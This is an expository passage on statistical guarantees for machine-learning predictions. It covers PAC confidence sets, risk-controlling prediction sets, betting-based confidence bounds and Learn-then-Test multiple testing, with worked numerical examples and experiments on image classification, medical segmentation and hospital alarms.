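*PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) gave a method for neural networks, which Vovk's result had lacked, and stated the problem in Valiant's terms. It uses the model's probabilities for the possible answers as scores. The algorithm looks for the highest threshold that gives at most k errors on the calibration examples, because a higher threshold gives smaller sets. It remains to determine how large k can be.

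To connect this with PAC learning, Park and colleagues replace each calibration example with the probability that the model gave to the true answer, and label each of these probabilities "yes". A threshold is then a simple classifier that predicts "yes" for every number at or above it. The classifier makes a mistake exactly when the prediction set misses the true answer, so any PAC bound for thresholds also applies to the sets.

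Since the VC dimension of a threshold is 1, the standard VC bound says that, with probability at least 1−δ, every threshold satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + √((ln(2n) + 1 + ln(4/δ)) / n)

For 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, the numerator is 7.6 + 1 + 4.4, or about 13.0, and the square root is 0.114. This added term is already larger than the 10% tolerance, so even for a threshold with no errors on the 1,000 examples, the bound would only guarantee an error rate of at most 11.4%.

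The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for all thresholds at once and for any mixture of "yes" and "no" labels. Here every label is "yes", and raising the threshold can only add errors. Park and colleagues use this to prove a direct bound. Assuming that the scores vary continuously, some fixed threshold has a true error rate of exactly α. The algorithm fails only if it picks a higher threshold, which requires that the fixed one produced at most k errors. The probability of failure is therefore at most the binomial tail, and the developer takes the largest k for which the tail is below δ. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is equivalent to Vovk's.

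The table applies the four rules to the running example. The last two columns come from exact calculations that assume no ties between scores.

| Rule | Errors allowed in 1,000 | Average error rate | Error rate not exceeded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC bound | No threshold qualifies | – | – |
| Hoeffding bound (Proposition 2a) | 60 | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Binomial bound (Proposition 2b; Park and colleagues) | 84 | 8.5% | 10.0% |
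| Plain split conformal prediction | 99 | 10.0% | 11.6% |

Plain split conformal prediction allows the most errors because it doesn't have to keep a failure probability below a set limit. The Hoeffding bound is stricter than required, so its prediction sets are larger than necessary.

### Experiments with neural networks

To keep the sets small, Park and colleagues adjusted the model's probabilities before calibrating the threshold. Neural networks are often overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common correction, raises all the probabilities for an input to the same power, fitted on separate data, and rescales them to add up to 1. This keeps the order of the answers for each input but can change how answers compare across inputs. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 1/3 each for one image, and 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for another. A threshold low enough to include the second answer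 for the second image also includes all three for the first. If the correction turns 3/4 and 1/4 into roughly 1/2 each, a threshold of 0.4 includes two answers for the second image and none for the first. The guarantee holds with or without the correction, which affects only the size of the sets.

The main experiments used a tolerance of 1% and a failure probability of one in 100,000, both much stricter than in the running example. The first experiment used 20,000 calibration images and ResNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 21% on the ImageNet benchmark. With this many images, the VC bound adds 3.5 percentage points to the observed error, which exceeds the 1% tolerance, so it could not certify any threshold. The binomial bound allows about 140 errors among the 20,000 images. The resulting sets were much larger for images that ResNet had labelled incorrectly, so a large set was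 a useful warning of a possible error. Lowering the tolerance increased the size of the sets far more than lowering the failure probability did.

Two older classifiers, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, had measured set errors of 0.66% and 0.61%, both within the tolerance. Their own error rates were 48% and 29%, and the less accurate classifier needed larger sets. Temperature scaling made the sets smaller for AlexNet but larger for GoogLeNet, so a developer may want to try both versions. (To keep the guarantee intact, the comparison should use data other than the calibration set.)

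Park and colleagues also compared their sets with a simple alternative that adds the most probable answers until the model's probabilities total 99%. This method missed the 1% error target on both ImageNet and a robot simulation. With temperature scaling, it came close to the target on ImageNet, but its sets were much larger than those of Park and colleagues.

In the second experiment, a network followed an object through a video and predicted the four coordinates of a box around it. The prediction set was a region of possible boxes. The data came from 99 videos, and each pair of neighbouring frames counted as one example. Park and colleagues give the size of the calibration set as 22,761 in one place and 5,000 in another. The VC bound fails at either size, since it adds 3.3 or 6.8 percentage points respectively. The binomial bound has a more serious problem here, because it assumes independent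 examples and neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical. Thousands of frames from a few dozen videos contain much less information than thousands of separate videos would, so the stated failure probability is not reliable for new videos.

The third experiment used the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. A model predicted the robot's next 20 states, and the prediction set had to contain the whole path. With 5,000 simulated runs for calibration, the VC bound again certified nothing, while the binomial bound allows about 22 errors. Temperature scaling shrank the sets considerably. Adding up the model's uncertainty from step to step also shrank them, but by less. The runs can be independent here because the experimenters can start each one afresh.

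A smaller test on hospital alarms, with 1,000 calibration examples, is closer to the running example. The model predicted whether a low-oxygen alarm for a young child was real or false, with a tolerance of 2%. Park and colleagues proposed silencing an alarm when the prediction set contained only "false". On the test data this silenced 176 of 630 false alarms, but also 13 of 187 real ones. The 2% applies to all alarms, not just the silenced ones, so their statement that a silenced alarm is false with a probability of at least 98% does not follow from the guarantee. Of the 189 silenced alarms, 6.9% were real, although the error rate over all 817 alarms was 1.6%, within the tolerance.

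Even 1.6% is higher than expected. With a failure probability of one in 100,000, the binomial bound allows only three errors among the 1,000 calibration alarms, which corresponds to an average error rate of 0.4%. The excess may arise because the alarms came from only 100 patients, and alarms from the same patient are unlikely to be independent.

Park and colleagues also ran two small regression experiments with the running example's 10% tolerance and 5% failure probability, using at most 100 calibration examples. The measured error rates were 6.0% and 12.5%. The second result does not contradict the guarantee, which allows the error rate to exceed the tolerance for up to 5% of calibration sets. The measurement is also noisy because the test set is small.

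### Conformal methods that reuse the training data

Split conformal prediction uses some examples only for training and others only for calibration. Other conformal methods use all the data for both purposes, which usually gives smaller sets. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, found that two important methods of this kind do not come with a confidence level.

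For each possible answer to a new input, full conformal prediction adds the input and that answer to the data, retrains the model and keeps the answer if the model's error on it is not unusually large. It has the same guarantee in expectation as the split version. The jackknife+ trains n models, each with a different example left out, and uses the errors on the left-out examples to set the width of an interval. It guarantees an average error rate of at most 2α.

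Bian and Barber prove that, for either method and any distribution with continuously varying inputs, some learning algorithm produces an error rate of at least 1 − 1/n² with probability at least

α − 6√(ln n / n)

As n grows, this probability approaches α. The guarantee in expectation can therefore hold at 10% when one training set in ten gives a predictor that is almost always wrong and the other nine give predictors that are almost always right. For 1,000 examples, the formula is negative and so uninformative. For 100,000 examples and a tolerance of 10%, it gives a probability of at least 3.6%.

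The proof uses an artificial learning algorithm that assigns each input a code number. To make a prediction, it adds the codes of the training inputs and the new input, modulo a fixed number, and the total determines whether the prediction is sensible or absurd. In the jackknife+, each model is trained with one example left out. When the model predicts that example, the missing code is added back, so the total is the same for every model. For about one training set in ten, this total makes all these predictions sensible, so the measured errors are small and the interval is narrow. But a new input has a different code, and most of the models make absurd predictions for it.

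This cannot happen with split conformal prediction. Once the model is fixed, its errors on the calibration examples are independent, so a large calibration set gives a reliable estimate of the errors on new data. In the jackknife+, every example helps train the models that are tested on the other examples, so all the measured errors can be misleading at once. These methods may still work with ordinary learning algorithms despite Bian and Barber's result, but a user who wants a confidence level needs a further assumption, for instance that leaving out one example barely changes the model's predictions.

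CV+ is a compromise that splits the data into K groups of m examples and leaves out one group at a time. The errors within a group are independent once the corresponding model is fixed, and Bian and Barber prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error rate is at most

2α + √(2 ln(K/δ) / m)

This guarantee has both a tolerance and a confidence level, but it is weak for small samples. With 1,000 examples in total, α at 10% and δ at 5%, the bound is 53% for ten groups and 32% for two. A developer who needs a 10% tolerance with 95% confidence at this sample size is better off with a separate calibration set.

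## Risk-controlling prediction sets: from missed labels to graded losses

With a separate calibration set, a developer can limit how often a prediction set misses the right answer. But some mistakes are worse than others. A model that outlines a tumour on a scan may leave out 2% of the tumour's pixels or all of them, and overlooking a stroke is worse than overlooking a minor complaint. In 2021 Bates and colleagues extended the method to any loss that never rises as the prediction set grows, which covers both cases. A risk-controlling prediction set is one that has the high-probability guarantee for such a loss.

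A graded loss is also useful when an example has several right answers. Suppose a photograph shows five objects and the prediction set includes four of them. If the loss is the share of objects missed, it is 0.2. A conformal method that accepts only complete sets would count this as a full error, the same as a set that includes none of the five.

### The procedure

The developer needs a family of prediction sets controlled by one setting λ, where a larger λ is more cautious. (For a classifier with a threshold on its scores, λ can be one minus the threshold.) The sets must be nested, meaning that an answer in the set at one λ is also in the set at every larger λ. At the largest λ the set contains every possible answer and the loss is zero. The developer then takes three steps:

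1. For each λ, average the losses on the calibration examples.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound R⁺(λ), a number that is at least as large as the true risk R(λ) with probability at least 1−δ.
3. Start at the most cautious setting and lower λ for as long as the bound stays below α.

The chosen setting is the smallest one from which every more cautious setting also passes:

λ̂ = inf{λ : R⁺(λ′) < α for all λ′ ≥ λ}

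When the loss is 0 or 1 and the bound is binomial, the procedure for risk-controlling prediction sets is the same as the method of Vovk and of Park and colleagues.

The guarantee holds for any nested family, but some families give larger sets than others. When the loss depends on which diagnosis is missed, Bates and colleagues suggest ranking the diagnoses by loss times estimated probability. In their MRI example, a stroke with a probability of 1% has an expected loss of 100 × 0.01 = 1, while "normal" with a probability of 90% has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so "stroke" enters the set before "normal". They prove that if the probabilities are correct, no other sets with the same or lower risk are smaller on average.

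Most of the bounds for step 2 require losses between 0 and 1, so the developer has to divide the losses in this example by 100. The tolerance then applies to the rescaled losses. If 2% of patients have strokes and missing any other diagnosis adds little loss, a model that always returns an empty list has a risk of about 2% and would pass at a tolerance of 10%. The tolerance has to be well below 2% to be useful, and lower tolerances require more data. As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for a tolerance of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. With fewer examples, the guarantee still holds, but the sets become larger than necessary.

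### Why one bound at a time is enough

The bound in step 2 is valid for a setting the developer fixed in advance, but here the developer uses the data to choose it. The argument that this is safe for missed answers also applies to graded losses, because the risk is monotone.

Let λ* be the smallest setting whose true risk is at most α. λ* is unknown, but it does not depend on the calibration sample. Assume for simplicity that the risk varies continuously with λ, so that the risk at λ* is exactly α. Suppose the procedure fails and picks a λ̂ with a risk above α. Because the risk never rises with λ, λ̂ must be smaller than λ*. By the rule in step 3, the bound at λ* is then below α. Since the true risk at λ* is α, the bound is below the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ.

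The procedure can fail only if the bound fails at λ*, however many settings the developer tries. The same argument works without continuity. If the settings form a grid, the most cautious setting whose risk exceeds α takes the place of λ*.

The argument fails if a developer searches freely among settings whose risk is not monotone. If 20 unrelated settings each have a true risk just above 10%, each has a nearly 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, so a developer who keeps whichever setting passes will usually end up with a bad one. Nested sets prevent this because a sample with a low average loss at one setting has an average at least as low at every more cautious setting, which leaves only one chance of failure instead of 20.

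Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, consider a hospital that wants to select cancer patients who are unlikely to have an adverse event within, say, three months. The hospital selects patients whose predicted survival is above a threshold, and the risk is the event rate among them. A stricter threshold can raise this rate because it removes patients who would not have had an event as well as patients who would. Sesia and Svetnik note that searching L thresholds with bounds that each hold for only a single threshold can increase the failure probability from δ to as much as L × δ. The increase is usually smaller because neighbouring thresholds select mostly the same patients, but in their experiments such a search still did not reliably meet the target.

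Requiring every more cautious setting to pass first already gives some protection without monotonicity, although Bates and colleagues write that they would then need a bound that holds at all settings at once. Learn-then-Test builds on this requirement to drop the monotonicity condition.

### From an average loss to a bound

For a loss of 0 or 1, the exact binomial tail gives the best bound, with its limit of 84 errors in the running example. Graded losses need other tools. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, the source of the margin in Vovk's Proposition 2a. If R̂ is the average loss on n calibration examples and R is the true risk, then

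P(R̂ ≤ R − x) ≤ e^(−2nx²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for x gives the upper confidence bound

R⁺ = R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For the running example the square root is 0.0387, so the average loss must be below 6.13%. If each loss is 0 or 1, this means at most 61 errors, while Vovk's version allows 60 because it ranks the new example together with the calibration examples. The bound is loose because it allows for the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. A loss of 0 or 1 with an error rate of 10% has a variance of only 0.09.

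Hoeffding also proved a sharper form. For any t below R,

P(R̂ ≤ t) ≤ e^(−n × h(t, R)), where h(t, R) = t ln(t/R) + (1−t) ln((1−t)/(1−R))

Since h(t, R) is never smaller than 2(t−R)², this form is at least as good as the simple one. The developer substitutes 10% for R and the observed average for t, and approves the setting if the right-hand side is below 5%. The right-hand side is 4.2% for 77 errors and 5.6% for 78, so the setting can be approved with at most 77 errors.

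An inequality of Bentkus's compares graded losses with errors:

P(R̂ ≤ t) ≤ e × P(at most ⌈nt⌉ errors in n, at a rate of R)

where ⌈nt⌉ is nt rounded up and e is 2.718. In other words, a low average is at most about 2.7 times as likely with graded losses as with 0-or-1 losses of the same mean. For 80 errors the binomial tail is 1.8%, and multiplying by e gives 4.8%, so the limit is 80. The exact binomial calculation reaches 84 because it doesn't need the factor e.

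The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound uses the smaller of the last two right-hand sides. Choosing between them needs no correction because both are proven limits on the same probability. Bentkus's is smaller in the running example, but the Hoeffding form is smaller when losses are close to zero. If every calibration loss is zero, the Hoeffding form gives (1−R)^n, which is the exact probability for 0-or-1 losses, while Bentkus's inequality gives e times as much.

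None of these bounds takes account of how much the losses vary. Bates and colleagues point to the extreme case in which every example has the same loss. The observed average then equals the true risk, and no safety margin is necessary. Yet the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound would still reject any average above 8.0%. An older remedy, the empirical Bernstein bound, estimates the standard deviation σ̂ from the data:

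R⁺ = R̂ + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

It does well when the losses vary little, but its constants are larger than necessary. For 0-or-1 losses it allows only 69 errors.

### A bound from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, found a tighter bound that also adapts to the variance. Imagine a bettor who wants to show that the risk is lower than some value R. The bettor starts with one unit of money and chooses a stake ν between 0 and 1 before seeing each example. An example with loss L then multiplies the bettor's money by

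1 + ν(R − L)

If the true risk is R, this factor is 1 on average, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, if the bettor's money cannot go below zero in a fair game, the chance of it ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ at 5%, a bettor who reaches 20 units can rule out R. The upper confidence bound is the smallest R that the bettor can rule out.

Suppose every example has a loss of 4%, and the bettor wants to rule out a risk of 10%. At the full stake, the money grows by 6% with each example and passes 20 units after 52 examples. The sharper Hoeffding form would need 119 examples. Large stakes are safe here because the losses are steady. If losses were 0 or 1, a single error at full stake would lose 90% of the money, so the bettor would have to stake less and the money would grow more slowly.

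Bates and colleagues use a version that sets each stake from the variance of the losses so far. The stake must not depend on the loss the bettor is about to see. The result also depends on the order of the examples, so a developer must fix the order in advance rather than reshuffle the examples until a setting passes. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting.

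The table shows what each bound allows in the running example, first for 0-or-1 losses and then for the extreme case in which all 1,000 losses are equal. The betting figure in the first column assumes the errors are spread evenly through the sample.

| Bound | Errors allowed in 1,000 | Highest average allowed if all losses are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 61 | 6.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 69 | 9.1% |
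| Sharper Hoeffding | 77 | 7.8% |
| Waudby-Smith–Ramdas (betting) | about 77 | 9.7% |
| Bentkus, and Hoeffding–Bentkus | 80 | 8.0% |
| Exact binomial | 84 | Not applicable |

Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on a million simulated samples per setting. The betting bound was the tightest for every graded loss they tried and close to Hoeffding–Bentkus for 0-or-1 losses. They recommend the betting bound for all graded losses with an upper limit and the exact binomial bound for 0-or-1 losses. The normal approximation, which Langford warned against for error counts, often fell short of the stated confidence level, especially when the true risk was small.

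If a loss has no upper limit, no method can give a useful bound without further assumptions, because a loss large enough to dominate the average may be so rare that it never appears in the calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that any bound valid for all such losses must be infinite with probability at least 1−δ. One solution is to assume a limit on the standard deviation relative to the mean, but then the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

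### Experiments

Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on five tasks. In the first, they gave each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a random loss between 0 and 1 for missing it. They calibrated on 30,000 images and tested on 20,000, with α and δ both at 10%, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The procedure kept the risk at the intended level with sets of reasonable size.

Another task used ImageNet's tree of classes, in which a particular breed belongs under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". An unsure model could return a broader category. The loss was zero if the returned category contained the true class. Otherwise, it was the number of steps up the tree from the returned category to the nearest one containing the true class, divided by the tree's depth of 14. The 5% tolerance therefore allowed an average of 0.7 steps. The procedure again controlled the risk, and most of the categories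 it returned were fairly specific.

The protein task shows what happens with too few examples. The model predicted distances between parts of a protein, and the tolerance was an average error of 2 ångströms with δ at 10%. There were only 35 proteins for calibration. The distances ranged from 2 to 20 ångströms, so the simple Hoeffding margin would be about 3.3 ångströms, more than the whole tolerance. Bates and colleagues call the exact bounds "hopelessly conservative" here and used the normal approximation, which nearly controlled the risk. (The true distances were not available either, so they drew them from the model's own predictions.)

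Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, give a detailed picture of the risks that users can expect. Their model marks 12 organs on CT scans, and the loss is the share of an organ's volume that it misses. They calibrated a separate threshold for each organ on 150 scans and tested on 86, with δ at 10% and tolerances of 5% and 10%. Over 20 random splits, every organ's measured risk was within the tolerance at least 95% of the time. The average over all organs and both tolerances was 2.8%. By contrast, the usual fixed threshold of 0.5 exceeded the 10% tolerance for six of the 12 organs. (The calibration scores came from five versions of the model, each scoring scans it had not trained on, whereas the proof assumes a single fixed model.)

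On scans from another collection, these thresholds failed to keep the missed share of seven organs within the 10% tolerance. For the duodenum, it rose from 6% to 30%. Adhikary and colleagues therefore recalibrated on small samples of the new scans, where the choice of bound made a large difference. At this tolerance and confidence level, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound cannot certify any threshold with fewer than 22 scans, even if the model misses nothing, because 0.9^21 is still above 10%. With 25 scans, it certified only very low thresholds, and the model marked 21 wrong voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) for every voxel of real liver. The betting bound reduced this to 0.16 wrong voxels.

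With the betting bound, 25 scans gave usable thresholds for six organs, while Hoeffding–Bentkus needed 30 to 40. Both bounds were very cautious at 25 scans. With the betting bound, the average share missed was at most 1.2% for each of these six organs, far below the tolerance. The other six organs needed more scans or never reached a usable threshold, because when a model can barely detect an organ, it can meet the tolerance only by marking almost everything. The guarantee covers one organ at a time, and covering all 12 together roughly doubled the number of scans required.

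The guarantee covers only the average, so results for individual patients can be much worse. In the same test with 25 scans, at most 1% of scans exceeded the 10% tolerance for any organ when using the betting bound, but in the worst scan the model missed 64% of the organ.

Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, adapt the procedure to limit such bad cases. One of their targets is the average loss over the worst 10% of examples, which statisticians call the conditional value-at-risk. For any fixed number t, this tail average is at most

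E[t + max(L − t, 0) / 0.1]

The expression is the average of a transformed loss that still never increases as the prediction set grows, so the betting bound and the monotonicity argument apply to it. A well-chosen t makes the limit tight, but the developer has to choose t on separate data.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 1,781 images of gut polyps that Bates and colleagues had also used. They used 200 images to choose t and 800 for calibration, with a tolerance of 20% and a confidence level of 80%. Over 1,000 random splits, the tail average stayed within the tolerance 83% of the time, compared with 65% for a competing method that controls the tail average only in expectation. Protecting against bad cases made the predictions large under either method, with the typical prediction covering about eight times the area of the polyp. When Bates and colleagues controlled only the average loss,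 at a tolerance of 10%, their predictions were about the size of the polyp.

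## Learn-then-Test: choosing settings by hypothesis testing

The procedure of Bates and colleagues requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, and many common error rates do not meet this condition. Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not require it. The developer tests each candidate setting separately and keeps only those for which the calibration data give strong evidence of a low risk. As before, the guarantee is that the risk exceeds the tolerance α with probability at most δ. A setting can also consist of several numbers, such as two interacting thresholds.

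### Error rates that rise and fall

Suppose a model tags photographs by listing every label whose score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of listed labels that are wrong, but not always. For example, suppose a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle, and the model scores "dog" at 0.9, "cat" at 0.8 and "bicycle" at 0.7. With a threshold of 0.65, the model lists all three labels, and a third of them are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes "bicycle", so half of the remaining labels are wrong. Raising it to 0.85 also removes "cat", which leaves only the correct label "dog".

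Selective prediction has the same problem. Here the model declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and the risk is the error rate among the questions that it does answer:

P(the answer is wrong | the model answers)

Suppose the model answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 10 wrong, an error rate of 5%. A stricter threshold leaves 100 answers, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate rises to 8% because the stricter threshold removed 98 right answers and only two wrong ones.

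The monotonicity argument for nested prediction sets therefore doesn't apply, and the developer has to account for the chance that each bad setting passes its test by luck.

### One hypothesis for each setting

Learn-then-Test has four steps:

1. List the candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N before looking at the calibration data.
2. Give each candidate the null hypothesis that its risk is too high, R(λⱼ) > α.
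3. Compute a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration data.
4. Apply a multiple test that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ, and approve the settings whose hypotheses it rejects.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true hypothesis. Here, each hypothesis is that a particular setting's risk exceeds α, so rejecting a true one means approving a setting whose risk is too high.

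When the loss is either 0 or 1, the p-value is the binomial tail probability. For graded losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. In selective prediction, n is the number of questions the model answers. If it answers 400 of the 1,000 questions, a single threshold fixed in advance passes with at most 29 errors, or 7.25% of the answers. If it answers all 1,000, the limit is 84 errors, or 8.4%.

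The risk can also be something other than an average, such as a quantile. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, show how to turn any upper confidence bound into a p-value, which is the smallest failure probability at which the bound is at most α. They use this to test a wireless scheduler's 90th-percentile delay, the delay that 90% of packets stay below. A scheduler that passed a test for an average delay of at most 10 milliseconds still delayed more than 10% of packets by longer than 10 milliseconds.

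The main theorem says that

P(every approved setting has a risk of at most α) ≥ 1−δ

A setting is bad if its risk exceeds α. The bad settings are exactly those whose null hypotheses are true, so the probability of approving any of them is at most the family-wise error rate, which is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every approved setting has a risk of at most α. The proof requires no assumption about how the risk changes from one setting to the next.

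Because the theorem covers all approved settings at once, the developer may pick any of them, for any reason, and may use the same calibration data to decide. For example, they could choose the threshold that gives the longest lists of labels, or the one that needs the least computation.

Sometimes no setting passes. The theorem then holds trivially, but the developer has nothing to deploy. This cannot happen with prediction sets that can grow to include every answer, since the full list has a loss of zero. But if a poor classifier gets 30% of its answers wrong at every threshold, no safe setting exists. Even when a safe setting does exist, there may be too few examples for it to pass. With a tolerance of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, a threshold that leaves fewer than 29 answers cannot pass even if all of them are right.

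Raising δ after an empty result until something passes makes the test invalid. Farzaneh and Simeone note that a test with p-values is valid only if the developer chose the level before seeing them.

### Bonferroni and the cost of many candidates

The simplest multiple test is the Bonferroni correction, which approves a setting if its p-value is at most δ/N. By the union bound, the probability of approving any bad setting is at most N × δ/N = δ. This holds however the p-values depend on each other, which matters because they all come from the same calibration examples.

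With 1,000 thresholds and a failure probability of 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.005%. The exact binomial tail is 0.0037% for 64 errors in 1,000 and 0.0061% for 65, so the developer can approve thresholds with at most 64 errors. The limit falls slowly as the number of candidates grows:

| Candidate settings | Errors allowed in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84 |
| 10 | 75 |
| 100 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 64 |
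| 1,000,000 | 52 |

The logarithm from PAC learning is behind this pattern. If the developer uses the simple Hoeffding p-value, e^(−2n(α−R̂)²), where R̂ is the average loss on the calibration set, the Bonferroni condition becomes

R̂ ≤ α − √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The square root is the margin from agnostic learning, with the number of settings in place of the number of rules. For 1,000 settings, ln N is 6.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, which gives a margin of 7.0 percentage points and allows only 29 errors. The exact tail requires a much smaller margin, but that margin grows with the number of settings in roughly the same way.

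Farzaneh and Simeone test 12 versions of a classifier for pictures of clothing on 10,000 calibration images. They set both α and δ to 20%, so a version passes only if its p-value is at most 1.7%. Eight versions have observed error rates above 20% and fail. The other four have error rates of about 16% and pass, with p-values below one in a trillion.

They also report that the version with the lowest observed error exceeded the tolerance in 53 of 100 runs, compared with 3 for Learn-then-Test. This difference is puzzling because they also used the lowest observed error to choose among the versions that Learn-then-Test approved. The version with the lowest observed error always has the smallest p-value, so it passes whenever any version does. The two rules therefore choose the same version in those runs, and the difference can only come from runs in which no version passed.

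Bonferroni is usually stricter than necessary. Two neighbouring thresholds may give different results on only one or two of the 1,000 examples, so the 1,000 tests give far fewer than 1,000 separate chances of a lucky result. The true family-wise error rate is then well below δ.

### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ by N. The developer puts the settings in order, usually starting with the one most likely to be safe, and tests each at the full level δ. Testing stops at the first setting that fails, and the developer approves all the settings before it.

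The proof resembles the one for risk-controlling prediction sets, except that λ* is now the first bad setting in the order. The procedure can approve a bad setting only if λ* passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If the loss is monotone and the settings are ordered from most to least cautious, the two procedures are the same.

In the running example, the developer can allow 84 errors at every step, even with 1,000 thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the family-wise error rate equals the probability that λ* passes its test, so the rate is exactly δ if the p-value for λ* is uniformly distributed.

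The developer must choose the order without using the calibration data, but can use prior knowledge or separate data. If the developer sorted the thresholds by their calibration errors, the first one tested might have a low error only by chance, and the proof would fail because λ* would depend on the sample.

The guarantee still holds if the order is bad, but the search may be useless because it stops at the first failure. In selective prediction, the strictest threshold may leave too few answers to pass any test, so a search that starts there would stop immediately. If the developer doesn't know where the safe settings are, the search can start from several places. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest about 20 evenly spaced starting points, each with a level of δ/20. In the running example, this allows 73 errors at each step, compared with 84 for a single start and 64 for Bonferroni.

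### Moving the error budget through a graph

Graphical testing includes fixed-sequence testing as a special case. Frank Bretz and colleagues developed it for clinical trials, where a drug might have two major and two minor outcomes to test. Each setting i starts with a budget δᵢ, and the budgets add up to δ. Arrows between settings have weights, and the weights on the arrows leaving any setting add up to at most 1. The developer approves a setting if its p-value is within its budget. That budget then moves along the arrows, according to their weights, to settings that haven't yet passed, and the developer redraws the arrows to bypass the approved setting.

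Suppose two settings make 80 and 83 errors in 1,000, and each starts with a budget of 2.5%. This budget allows 81 errors, so only the first would pass under Bonferroni. In a graph with arrows in both directions, the first setting passes and its 2.5% moves to the second, which then has the full 5%. That allows 84 errors, so the second passes too.

The budgets can grow during the search without raising the family-wise error rate above δ. Before the procedure first approves a bad setting, it has approved only good ones, so each bad setting has at most the budget it would have if every good setting had passed. These maximum budgets are fixed numbers that add up to at most δ. By the union bound over the bad settings, the probability of approving any bad setting is therefore at most δ.

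The graph has to suit the problem. For two thresholds that each make the model more cautious, Angelopoulos and colleagues try one graph that spreads the budget across all values of the first threshold and then moves it towards less cautious values of the second. Another graph puts the whole budget on the most cautious pair and spreads it outwards from there. This graph works well if most of the cautious pairs pass, but if they fail, little of the budget reaches the less cautious pairs.

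### Several risks at once

A developer may want to limit two error rates at once, with separate tolerances α₁ and α₂. The null hypothesis for a setting is then that one or both error rates exceed their tolerances. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each error rate and use the larger one.

Using the largest p-value as the combined p-value is valid without dividing δ between the risks. If the null hypothesis is true, at least one risk exceeds its tolerance. The largest p-value can be at or below u only if the p-value for that risk is too, which happens with probability at most u. For example, suppose a setting makes 80 errors of one kind in 1,000 examples, with a tolerance of 10%, and 35 of another kind, with a tolerance of 5%. The p-values are 1.8% and 1.4%, so the combined p-value is 1.8%, and a single setting fixed in advance passes at the 5% level. With probability at least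 95%, every approved setting meets both tolerances. Adding risks makes it harder for a setting to pass, since it must do well on all of them.

Testing only one risk gives no protection against the others. Farzaneh and Simeone compared 256 versions of their wireless scheduler on the average delays of two classes of users, with tolerances of 10 and 12 milliseconds. When they tested only the first delay, the chosen version exceeded the second tolerance in 83% of 100 runs. When they tested only the second, the chosen version exceeded the first tolerance in 87% of runs.

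Separate risks can also protect groups that an average would hide. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, add one risk for each class of answers. To limit the average loss L within class y, they give every example outside the class a loss of exactly α:

E[L × 1{class is y} + α × 1{class is not y}] ≤ α

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Examples outside the class don't affect whether the inequality holds, so it holds exactly when the average loss inside the class is at most α. The developer can then compute the ordinary p-values using all n examples.

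### Experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, all with a failure probability of 10%.

| Task | Calibration examples | Tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for COCO photographs | 4,000 | 20% of listed labels wrong |
| ImageNet with abstention | 5,000 | 15% of answers wrong |
| Medical spending with abstention | 3,946 | Mean squared error of 0.1 among answers |
| CIFAR-10 with outlier detection | 8,000 | 5% of normal images flagged; 1% of the rest without the right answer |
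| Object detection in COCO photographs | 3,000 | 50% for missed objects; 50% for outlines; 25% for labels |

The first task used photographs of everyday scenes with 80 possible labels and 1,001 candidate thresholds. The choice of test made little difference in a variant with a loose tolerance of 50%, where the median list had six labels with fixed-sequence testing and five with Bonferroni.

The medical task used survey data on 15,784 households, half of them for training. One model predicted a household's yearly medical spending and a second predicted the size of the first model's error. If the second prediction was above a threshold, the system abstained. (The p-values need losses between 0 and 1, so the tolerance of 0.1 must refer to a rescaled error and not to dollars.)

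For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the system either flagged an image as an outlier or returned a prediction set. The outlier check and the prediction set each had a threshold with 1,001 candidate values, so there were about a million pairs to test. Over 1,000 random splits, graphical testing exceeded at least one tolerance in about 10% of runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues had set the allowed failure probability at 10%, so the procedure was barely more conservative than it needed to be. The system also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet images as outliers.

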